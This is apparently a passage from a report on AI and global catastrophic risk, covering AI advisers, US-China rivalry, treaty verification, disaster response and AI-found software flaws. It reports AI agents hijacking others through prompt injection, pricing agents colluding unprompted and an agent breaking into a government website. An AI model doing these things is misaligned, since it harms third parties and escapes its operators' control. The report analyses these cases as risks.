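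Leaders can use human forecasters and AI together. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident.

### Advisers that share errors or flatter

A leader might ask several AI models for advice and take their agreement as confirmation. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If all advisers are equally accurate and unbiased, and r is the correlation between their errors, then averaging n of them leaves

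remaining squared error = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

as a share of one adviser's squared error.

| Number of advisers | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 47% | 85% |
| 10 | 28% | 79% |
| No limit | 20% | 77% |

Three people with typical human correlations would therefore improve on a single adviser far more than any number of these models could. Spiro tested older models, and newer ones may differ more from one another. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) finds that a group of models forecasts best when its members are accurate and make different mistakes. Adding models indiscriminately can make the group's forecasts worse. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the best ten.

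If governments followed the same AI model, their shared errors would also make a catastrophe less likely where a single government's mistake could cause it, but more likely where at least one government needs to raise the alarm. In the earlier example of ten governments considering solar geoengineering, independent mistakes gave a 40% chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead. If all ten followed the same model, that chance would fall to 5%. But if they were judging whether a new virus was dangerous, with the same 5% chance of error, following one model would raise the chance that all ten missed the danger from almost zero to 5%.

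It is unclear how far people adopt AI's errors. Spiro detected no influence on a forecasting website after ChatGPT's release, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The site's users were also skilled forecasters, who are probably less likely than hurried officials to copy a chatbot.

Flattery could instead push leaders' beliefs apart. A model that tends to agree with its user might tell each of two rival presidents that the other will back down. Nobody has measured this in real leaders, but the conspiracy experiments give some reason for concern. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people rated the AI as more collaborative, and its arguments as stronger, when it supported their suspicions than when it challenged them. In the version without safeguards, 26.5% of its checkable claims were false when it supported a conspiracy theory and 11.8%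 when it opposed one. A leader who chose advisers by how helpful they seemed might well choose a less accurate one. One simple precaution is to ask the model to assess both sides' positions without telling it which side is asking.

### Whether AI raises or lowers trust

Nobody knows AI's net effect on trust, partly because the experiments measure trust in different things. In Velez and colleagues' trial, covert persuasion made people less willing to recommend the chatbot but didn't detectably change how much they trusted it. Conversations about the Kirk assassination raised trust in the official explanation by about 5 points out of 100, while those about the Trump shooting made no clear difference. None of these trials followed people's trust in governments or news organisations for years, or compared it with what it would have been without AI.

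Whether persuasive chatbots leave people better or worse informed also depends on what they replace. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so an accurate chatbot could leave people better informed even while trying to persuade them. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

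More trust would make people safer only if the source deserved it. In the conspiracy experiment without safeguards, people's trust in AI rose more after a conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory than after one that argued against it. A population that trusted chatbots in this way might follow bad advice in a pandemic as quickly as good advice.

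## Cooperation and rivalry between states

Leaders who understand a danger may still be unable to deal with it alone, because viruses, fallout and carbon dioxide cross borders. States often fail to reach agreements that would leave all of them better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that states fight, even though war destroys things they could have divided between them, partly because they hide information from one another and can't bind themselves to keep their promises. Agreements among many states also suffer from free riding, in which a state benefits from others' efforts without contributing.

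### Why states miss agreements that would help them all

Suppose two states are dividing something worth one unit. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and each state loses 0.1 units whoever wins. A state that expects to win 65% of the time will accept no less than 0.55. If both expect to win 65% of the time, they need at least 1.1 units between them, so no division can satisfy both. Sharing information about their military strength would help, but each has reason to exaggerate, and some strengths disappear once a rival learns of them. For example, a state that proved it could break into its rival's command network would also show the rival what to repair.

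AI could make this worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that inspectors cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often misleading. Rivals are therefore likely to disagree about who is stronger. But *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that AI forecasters with strong track records could bring the two sides' expectations closer together. If a trusted forecast lowered both states' estimates to 55%, they would want only 0.9 units between them and could make a deal.

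Free riding is a different problem, because it can occur even when everyone knows the facts. If ten countries each spent one unit on monitoring for outbreaks, and each unit brought every country 0.3 units of benefit, each country would come out two units ahead. But a country that stopped paying would save one unit and lose only 0.3, so each would rather leave the work to the others.

AI could solve this by making contributions cheap. If it cut the cost of monitoring from one unit to 0.25, each country would pay for it out of self-interest, without a treaty. Similarly, many governments now favour solar panels because they are cheap. AI could also expose countries that aren't contributing, though somebody would still have to penalise them.

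AI safety research is less vulnerable to free riding, because one country's solution can protect everybody. Rendall and colleagues note that no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

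### How a future shift in power can cause a war now

A state that expects to become much weaker may want to fight before that happens. In an example based on Fearon's reasoning, states A and B divide one unit in each period. War reduces each state's payoff by 0.1 per period, and the winner takes the whole unit from then on. Today each has a 0.5 chance of winning, but from the next period AI will cut A's chance to 0.2.

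If A fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period. If it keeps the peace, the most B can give it is the whole unit now. From the next period, B could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it would never leave A more than 0.3. Over T periods, A therefore gets

fighting now = 0.4 × T

peace, at best = 1 + 0.3 × (T − 1)

| Periods | Fighting now | Peace, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
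| 7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

A prefers war now if the future is longer than seven periods, assuming B offers as much as it can. But B might offer only 0.1 per period, because a war would be worth no more than that to A by then. In that case, A would prefer to fight now if the future were longer than three periods.

Both states would be better off with a deal than a war. Over ten periods, each could expect four units from a war. If B gave A the whole unit now and 0.35 in each later period, A would get 4.15 and B would get 5.85. But once B was stronger, it could get 0.7 per period by fighting, so A has no reason to believe that B would settle for 0.65. The deal fails because B can't commit now to keeping it later, even though neither state has misjudged anything.

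The result depends on the strong assumptions that both states know all the numbers, that one war settles the matter permanently, and that A cares as much about distant periods as about the present. If A valued each period at less than about 86% of the one before, generous terms could keep the peace however long the future was. The example also assumes that A is certain the shift is coming. If A put the chance below two thirds, B could again offer enough to avoid a war. Rendall and colleagues suspect that such doubt is protecting the world now, because policymakers with no experience of superintelligent AI tend to dismiss it as science fiction. That protection will weaken if AI keeps improving.

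Several changes would make peace possible even if the shift were certain.

| Change | Effect on A's choice |
|---|---|
| War costs each state 0.15 or more per period | A always does better by keeping the peace |
| B shares enough AI that A's chance falls only to 0.3 | B can credibly leave A 0.4 per period, as much as A would get by fighting |
| A's chance falls in two steps, to 0.35 and then 0.2 | A prefers war only beyond 14 periods |
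| An outside power can force B to keep its promise | The offer of 0.35 becomes believable |

This reasoning might not lead the United States or China to attack the other, mainly because a nuclear war could destroy most of what they are competing for. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They add that a government might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, especially if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

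A government worried about a rival's AI programme might try a cyberattack on its data centres before resorting to war, because sabotage takes fewer resources. It is unclear whether this would stop the programme, and the rival might mistake it for the start of a larger attack.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to stay well ahead in AI, partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety and negotiate with China from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China wouldn't start a preventive war before the United States reached superintelligence. A large, visible American lead is the kind of shift that would tempt a rival to act early. Sharing some of the technology would reduce that temptation but also shrink the lead.

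### From an AI race to other hazards

Tension between great powers can raise the risk of catastrophe even without a war. It makes governments less willing to work together and pushes them to develop weapons they otherwise wouldn't. Ord guesses that the threat of great-power war adds about a tenth of all existential risk, including these peacetime effects.

| Hazard | How an AI race could make things worse | How it could help |
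|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | States refuse to limit their arsenals in case a rival's AI learns to find hidden missiles | Fear of accidents makes rivals want better communications |
| Pandemics | Laboratories withhold virus samples and AI models, and vaccine research looks like weapons research | Competing programmes give the world several chances at a vaccine |
| Climate change | Trade restrictions spread from chips to batteries and solar panels | Countries compete to build cheap electricity supplies |

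The nuclear row of the table has the clearest argument behind it. Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war. They don't extend the argument to pandemics or climate change, so the effects the table lists for those are plausible guesses.

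Rivalry also has real benefits. Governments that distrust each other are less likely to copy each other's mistakes, which in a pandemic could keep every country from choosing the same bad policy. Rivals also fund defences against each other, and some of these, such as vaccines, protect everyone. Nobody has measured whether these benefits outweigh the harm.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing at all. They say it isn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, and that most of the talk of a race comes from the United States. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and Donald Trump has declared that whoever wins AI "wins". But the United States has also repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which doesn't fit with an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could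 start racing because it believes the United States already is.

### Evidence of spillover

Disputes between great powers have damaged cooperation on unrelated hazards. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military contacts. The climate talks resumed within about three months, but high-level military contacts did not resume for more than a year. In July 2024, China halted nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan.

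The gap in climate talks probably did very little harm, because a few months hardly affect how much carbon dioxide builds up in the air. A year without military contacts is more worrying, since a crisis could have started at any time.

AI didn't cause either of these suspensions, but they show that tension over one subject can spread to others. AI could worsen the dispute over Taiwan because of the island's chip factories. Showing that AI rivalry had affected cooperation on other risks would require a case in which a government changed its position on arsenals, pathogens or emissions because of AI, not just a general decline in cooperation. New START expired in 2026 in the middle of an AI race, but Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The United States stayed out of the pandemic agreement that members of the World Health Organization adopted in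 2025, but its stated complaints about the organisation concerned Covid-19, money and political influence.

Rivals can also cooperate in one area despite a dispute in another. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, while they were pointing thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. Each wanted the disease gone whatever the other did, and vaccinating people revealed no military secrets. Cooperation on AI-designed vaccines might be harder, because the same models could help design weapons.

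### Tools for reaching and checking agreements

AI could help states overcome some of these obstacles. Forethought proposes three kinds of coordination tools: automated negotiation, checks on whether states are keeping a treaty, and "structured transparency", which means revealing what others need to know while keeping the rest private.

Negotiators have limited time, and a treaty among 20 countries has far more possible versions than they can discuss. AI could search through these versions and estimate which ones each country would accept. It could also use information that the parties wouldn't share with each other. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $60 and a seller would accept $50 or more, but each hides this in the hope of a better price. If both entered their limits into a confidential system, it could show that a deal is possible and suggest $55. Confidentiality would solve only part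 of the problem, because both would still have a reason to misstate their limits.

In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a simple device that measured nuclear material in a closed container and showed inspectors a light instead of the secret measurements. They never put it into regular use. An AI inspector could work in a similar way and handle far more complicated questions. It might examine a laboratory's full records inside a sealed computer, report only whether the laboratory had broken the rules, and then erase everything. But both sides would have to trust the model, the computer and the records it received.

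AI verification is needed most for biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which the treaty had no inspectors to discover. In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. But AI can't check a hidden laboratory, and a cheating state could keep its weapons work out of the records.

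Better detection helps most when it makes cheating no longer worthwhile. If a state gains five units by cheating successfully and loses 20 if others catch it, cheating is worthwhile on average as long as the chance of detection is below 20%. A tool that raised the chance from 10% to 30% would therefore change the state's decision, but a further rise to 90% would not affect it, because the state would already have reason not to cheat.

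False accusations could cancel out the benefit of using AI in laboratory inspections. If an AI system had a 1% chance of wrongly accusing each of 100 honest laboratories, each round of inspections would have a 63% chance of producing at least one false accusation. Human inspectors would have to check the accusations before anyone announced a violation.

The most ambitious proposal is for AI systems to enforce parts of a treaty. This would deal directly with the power-shift problem, because B could hand control of the payments to a system it couldn't later override. But B's growing strength comes from AI, and a state with much better AI than its rival may be able to break or deceive the system. The rival will know this when it decides whether to rely on the system. Commitment tools would therefore be most useful if states adopted them while still roughly equal.

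### Experiments with AI mediators and negotiators

*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested AI mediation on small groups of ordinary people in Britain who discussed divisive political questions. Each person wrote an opinion, and an AI drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support. The participants criticised the draft and the AI revised it. In one experiment, a randomly chosen participant in each group also acted as a mediator, and people preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. Groups were less divided after the AI-mediated discussions.

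This is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional diplomat might have done better. The participants also didn't have to give anything up, whereas a state that signs a treaty might have to destroy missiles. The experiment shows that AI can find words that people with different views will accept, which is part of diplomacy, but it doesn't test whether anybody would keep the agreement.

AI can also negotiate by itself. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues held an international competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with one another well over 100,000 times. Warm agents did better on the whole, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some agents used prompt injection, putting instructions in a message to hijack the AI that reads it.

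A government could hardly let an AI agent bargain over missiles if a foreign agent could take control of it through a message. It would be safer for AI to suggest terms to human negotiators, who would be slower but harder to hijack. All these experiments used outdated models, and newer ones may bargain better and resist such tricks more reliably, but they may also be better at inventing them.

### Collusion and threats

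The same tools can help a group make a deal at other people's expense. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had AI agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

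For the firms, this was successful cooperation, and states could cooperate in the same way. Two great powers might agree to keep advanced AI from everyone else, or their leaders might help each other stay in power. Forethought warns that coordination tools could let small cliques gain power over the rest of society and keep it. Publishing agreements would help outsiders object, but would reduce the confidentiality that makes the tools useful. A reasonable compromise is to keep the bargaining private and publish the result.

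States can also use tools for making binding promises to make binding threats. In the power-shift example, before AI changes the balance, each state can expect 0.4 units from fighting. If B irrevocably committed itself to fight unless it received 0.59, A would do slightly better by accepting the remaining 0.41 than by fighting. A would have the same incentive to commit first, and if both did so at once, they would be bound to fight over a unit they could have shared. Forethought warns of a race to extort rivals in this way, and that humanity could permanently commit itself to a choice before it was wise enough to choose well.

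These risks are greater for some tools than others. A system that checks whether a laboratory has broken a rule gives nobody much power to extort, though its owner might learn more than it should. Automatic enforcement is much more dangerous, because a mistake in the agreement would be as hard to reverse as the agreement itself. Governments could start with verification and leave enforcement to people.

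### The United States and China in 2026

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at several meetings in 2026. After Trump's visit to China in May, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from nonstate actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. The protocol could reduce biological risk by making it harder for terrorists to get the most useful models, but it would do little about models that anyone can already download.

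When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

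An incident channel could help because AI agents sometimes do things that nobody ordered. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese military network, as one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website, China might reasonably suspect the US government. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, but only if China believed it and the company knew what its agent had done. OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the Australian breach.

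Just before the dialogue was due to take place in Shenzhen in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

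The United States and China describe their AI agreement somewhat differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and China's State Council using "AI". This difference is probably harmless, but others are not. After the May meeting, the White House said that the leaders had agreed that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing North Korea's. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that Chinese statements affirmed neither claim. An alert channel would need more precise language, because the two governments could otherwise end up disputing what counts as a serious incident during one.

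*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders rebuffed calls from people in the American technology industry to slow AI development. Xi offered to work with the United States to prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). So far, the two governments have chosen measures that require little sacrifice. These address hidden information and accidents, but they do not limit the shift in power that each might fear.

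### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement on AI. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he is presenting Britain as an honest broker. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails".

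| Guardrail | What it could help with | What the announcement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong | Danger from AI itself | How to test this |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Hidden information | How quickly, and to whom |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Hidden information and cheating | Whether foreign experts could enter |
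| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Biological and cyber attacks | Who counts as a bad actor |

The proposal responds to rapid change in AI. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, Burnham quoted a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which said that AI companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. How far this would go was "highly uncertain", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

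The G20 is a sensible place to seek the compact because its members include the United States, China and four other nuclear-armed states. But it works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so the compact may be as vague as its least willing member wants. Britain has also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute. This may be more useful than the declaration, because a government that can borrow expert testers has less reason to leave the work to others. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

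Timing is another weakness. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) puts the leaders' meeting on 27 and 28 November 2027, a year after Burnham's announcement. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Common rules would spare British companies from facing stricter rules than their competitors, but waiting for an agreement gives any country that drags out the talks some influence over when Britain acts.

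### Whether fear of AI has helped with other hazards

Shared fear can lead rival states to make agreements. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both superpowers, and within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But those agreements dealt with nuclear war, the same danger that had frightened them. It is less clear that fear of AI would help governments agree about missiles or viruses.

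The September summit comes closest to an example, because the two governments announced the AI channel and the faster work on military communications together. Fear of AI could have encouraged both, but it is at least as likely that a friendlier relationship made both possible, or that military officials would have wanted better communications anyway. The May protocol could reduce biological risk if the governments carry it out, but it covers access to AI models and would not require either government to inspect laboratories or share virus samples.

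AI talks could still help indirectly. Officials who meet regularly to discuss incidents will know whom to call in a different emergency, and a method for checking AI models without exposing their secrets might later work for inspecting laboratories. But a government could also suspend the talks in anger, as China did with climate talks over Taiwan in 2022. It would be a good sign if the incident channel stayed open through the next such dispute.

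## Limiting the damage once a catastrophe has begun

Warnings and agreements won't stop every catastrophe, so total harm also depends on how bad each one gets. AI can change how severe a disaster is without changing how likely it is. Suppose an enormous volcanic eruption has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would starve two billion people, an average of 200,000 deaths a year. If AI helped save a tenth of those people by improving response and resilience, the average would fall by 20,000.

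### Natural hazards

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect AI to add little to natural risks because people don't cause asteroid strikes or supervolcanic eruptions. They say in a footnote that AI may help mitigate such risks.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right about how often these disasters happen. AI can't make a volcano erupt, and it could make asteroid impacts rarer by helping astronomers find and deflect asteroids. Their claim is weaker for damage. A severe geomagnetic storm, which the Sun causes by disturbing the Earth's magnetic field, would do most of its harm by knocking out power grids. The more a society relied on AI to run its hospitals, ports and farms, the more it would lose in such a storm. The general effects they list include political polarisation and an arms race that diverts resources, but not this kind of dependence, and nobody has measured how much harm it would add.

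The research review *Extinction of the human species* concludes, as Ord does, that natural hazards are very unlikely to cause human extinction. AI's effect on these hazards therefore matters mostly for how many people die in disasters that humanity survives.

### What AI has done in recent disasters

The best-measured gains so far are in forecasting. In September 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast model predicted about nine days ahead that Hurricane Lee would reach Nova Scotia, while conventional forecasts converged on that location about six days ahead. Broader comparisons, which are stronger evidence than a single storm, also show gains. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025, and found the AI model up to 20% better on some measures. Google researchers reported in 2024 that their flood model was about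 as reliable five days ahead as a leading global system was on the day, even for rivers without gauges.

Extra days of warning help only if people act on them. In 1985 an eruption of the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz killed about 23,000 people, most of them in the town of Armero. A month earlier, scientists had published a map showing that mudflows could reach the town, but nobody evacuated it in time. AI could search satellite radar data for swelling ground at volcanoes that have no instruments, which might give more towns advance warning.

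After a disaster, rescuers need to know which buildings are damaged. When a tornado struck Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, Microsoft researchers worked with the American Red Cross and used an AI model to map the damage from satellite images in less than two hours per image. Later checks showed that 86% of the buildings the model marked as damaged really were, but that it had missed 20% of the damaged buildings.

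AI can also help governments decide who gets aid. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo had no full register of poor households, so it used a model that estimated poverty from satellite images and phone records to choose who received emergency cash. Researchers found that this method wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer people than the geographic methods the government had considered. But it would have wrongly excluded 9–35% more people than a complete register, which a better-prepared country would already have.

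### Feeding people without sunlight

A large enough eruption, asteroid impact or nuclear war could fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues) models how many people the world could feed after a full-scale nuclear war between Russia and the United States. In what the paper calls a worst-case plausible shock to the climate, burning cities send 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. By the end of the second year, the world's croplands are 16°C colder on average and receive 85% less sunlight. The paper cites an earlier estimate that crop production would fall by 89% and three quarters of humanity would starve.

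If food trade stopped and nobody adapted, there would be enough food for 15% of the world's population. The table shows how this share rises as governments add each set of measures to the ones above it. These figures assume that everybody who is fed gets 2,100 kilocalories a day and everybody else gets nothing.

| Measures | Share fed without trade | Share fed with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Waste less food and divert some animal feed and biofuel crops to people | 29% | 52% |
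| Ration stored food and put people before animals and biofuel | 51% | 69% |
| Produce "resilient foods" that need less sunlight or warmth | 68% | 109% |

These figures are probably upper limits, because the model leaves out fighting, hoarding, economic collapse and damage to infrastructure.

**Stocks.** Countries normally keep some food in reserve in case the next harvest is poor. If they left that reserve untouched, the 29% in the first row would fall to 23%. The main limit is the amount of food in storage, but governments also need to know how much private traders hold and how long the cold will last. AI could help estimate traders' stocks from trade records. It would be less reliable at predicting how long the cold will last, because AI weather models learn from past weather, and no modern record includes anything like a nuclear winter.

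**Rationing.** Rationing is limited mostly by political will. Suppose a country has six months' food in store and its harvests meet half its needs. Its food will run out in a year, but would last 20 months if everyone ate a fifth less. Working that out doesn't require AI. Getting people to accept smaller meals and farmers to stop feeding grain to cattle is much harder. In the model without trade, using crops to feed people before animals or biofuel production raises the share of people fed from 37% to 51%.

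**Crop switching.** Farmers would have to grow hardier crops, and fertiliser would have to go to tropical farmland, where it would do more good. With trade, Rivers and colleagues estimate that relocated crops would supply about 350 kilocalories per person per day over the first 53 months, a sixth of what a person needs. AI could be especially useful here because lack of information is a serious limit. Millions of farmers would be growing unfamiliar crops in a climate nobody has farmed in, and an AI adviser could answer their questions in their own languages. But its advice would be partly guesswork, and farmers would still need seed.

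**Alternative foods.** Factories can feed natural gas to bacteria and turn the bacteria into edible protein. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that the United States could probably build enough of these factories before its food ran out, even if the disaster came without warning at the worst point in the crop year. The rest of the world might wait longer, since *Methane Single Cell Protein* estimates that meeting everyone's protein needs this way would take 2.5 to 4.5 years. In the model without trade, Nigeria is short of food in the first six months, so new foods arrive too late to prevent much of the starvation there.

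Physical capacity limits the production of alternative foods. The model's resilient foods also include crops grown in 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses, an area about the size of Mexico. AI can't supply the plastic sheeting or the welders, but it could help engineers design the factories and plan their construction before a disaster. Rivers and colleagues assume $30–300 million of such preparation in their scenario with trade.

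**Trade.** Political will is again the main limit. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) describes the global food trade as resilient to minor disruptions but vulnerable to major ones. During the 2007–08 food price crisis, several governments restricted exports over shortages far smaller than a global catastrophe would cause. AI could find new suppliers and shipping routes, but it couldn't make a government export grain while its own voters were hungry.

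Trade and resilient foods would feed more people in combination than the sum of their separate effects. Compared with the second row of the table, trade alone would feed another 18% of the world's population and resilient foods alone another 17%. Together they would feed another 58%, because countries that produced more than they needed could export the surplus. Rivers and colleagues also think countries would be more willing to export if they could produce more food, so a tested plan for making resilient foods might help keep trade going. Few countries could safely rely only on themselves. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which places would best withstand global catastrophes, finds that Australia is resilient to the widest range of them but would still need trade and international cooperation.

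The same preparations would help after an eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. Rivers and colleagues cite annual chances of about 0.01% for a supervolcanic eruption, 0.0001% for a large asteroid or comet impact and 1% for nuclear war, though the last figure is more uncertain. A food plan designed for volcanic eruptions might therefore be more likely to be needed after a nuclear war, although many nuclear wars would produce much less soot than this one.

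### Software flaws and infrastructure

Food factories, ports and water systems need electricity and working software, and AI may make both easier to attack. An attack during a famine could be especially deadly. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* finds that an infrastructure collapse would harm crops less in regions that depend less on fertilisers and pesticides, so the most productive modern farms could be among the worst affected.

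Attackers often get into computer systems through software flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, compared with another tracker's total of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to AI-assisted searches. Finding flaws is useful because it lets people fix them. The danger is that an attacker may find the same flaw before it is fixed.

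Project Glasswing shows how long that delay can be. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 so that selected organisations could use its Mythos model to find flaws in critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source software and reports flaws to its maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the figures that Anthropic had published by 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
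| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the figure of 217 and adds that Anthropic listed nearly 12,000 more findings but only 15 more fixes in about two months. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The count of 629 is fairer because it includes patches from maintainers who never replied to Anthropic, but it is still only 12% of the flaws reported.

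People cannot check possible software flaws as fast as they are found. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that staff had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Many of the unchecked flaws may be harmless. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six others as minor. False alarms make the backlog less dangerous than it looks, but they take up time that maintainers could spend on real flaws.

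The ledger also leaves out repairs that companies make to their own software, such as those reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Those issues may not be comparable with the flaws in the ledger, but a company with paid staff and control of its own code can probably fix problems faster than open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

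### Whether attackers are using the flaws

According to KIberblick, VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published security flaws and says this share has stayed steady as the total has grown. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, published in July, Poireault (2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

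But a steady share of a growing total still means more attacks. At 1.4%, attackers would have used about 670 of last year's 48,150 flaws, compared with 1,363 so far in 2026. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks, advises against calculating this share at all. More organisations can now register flaws, which raises the total without affecting the number that attackers use. The steady 1.4% could therefore hide a rise in the share of comparable flaws that attackers use.

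Google's count is narrower but also shows an increase. Google found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two thirds in the monthly rate (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

Attackers are also getting faster. KIberblick reports that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. An operator that always took 100 days to install a fix would have beaten attackers to more than half of the exploited flaws in 2025, but fewer than half in early 2026.

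Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study published flaws and fixes, rather than to find new flaws. A security company's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software, and Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its publication and five more groups within a week. Publishing a fix can therefore increase the danger for anyone who is slow to install it.

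Keeping flaws secret for longer wouldn't necessarily help. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore generally wait 30 days instead of 90 before disclosing serious flaws. It accepts that operators of critical infrastructure can't always make repairs that quickly. A water company, for example, might have to shut down its pumps to update the software that controls them. Anthropic says it will agree a schedule with the supplier in such cases.

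Slow-moving operators may gain more from software that gives attackers fewer ways in. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search of 25 open-source projects for such improvements. Removing an unneeded feature also removes any undiscovered flaws in it.

None of these counts measures harm to power grids or water systems. One long blackout during a famine could kill a great many people, so it matters more here than even a thousand thefts of customer data, which wouldn't be a global catastrophe. The figures show that defenders have less time than they used to, but not how often an attack on infrastructure would succeed.

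### When the power fails

AI tools for disaster response may stop working in the worst disasters. Data centres usually have enough fuel to run their generators for a few days at most, and a system that reads phone records gets no new data once the phone network is down. Emergency agencies could prepare by printing their plans and keeping a small AI model on a laptop with its own fuel generator, since solar panels would be of little use in a nuclear winter.

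## Overall assessments and why they disagree

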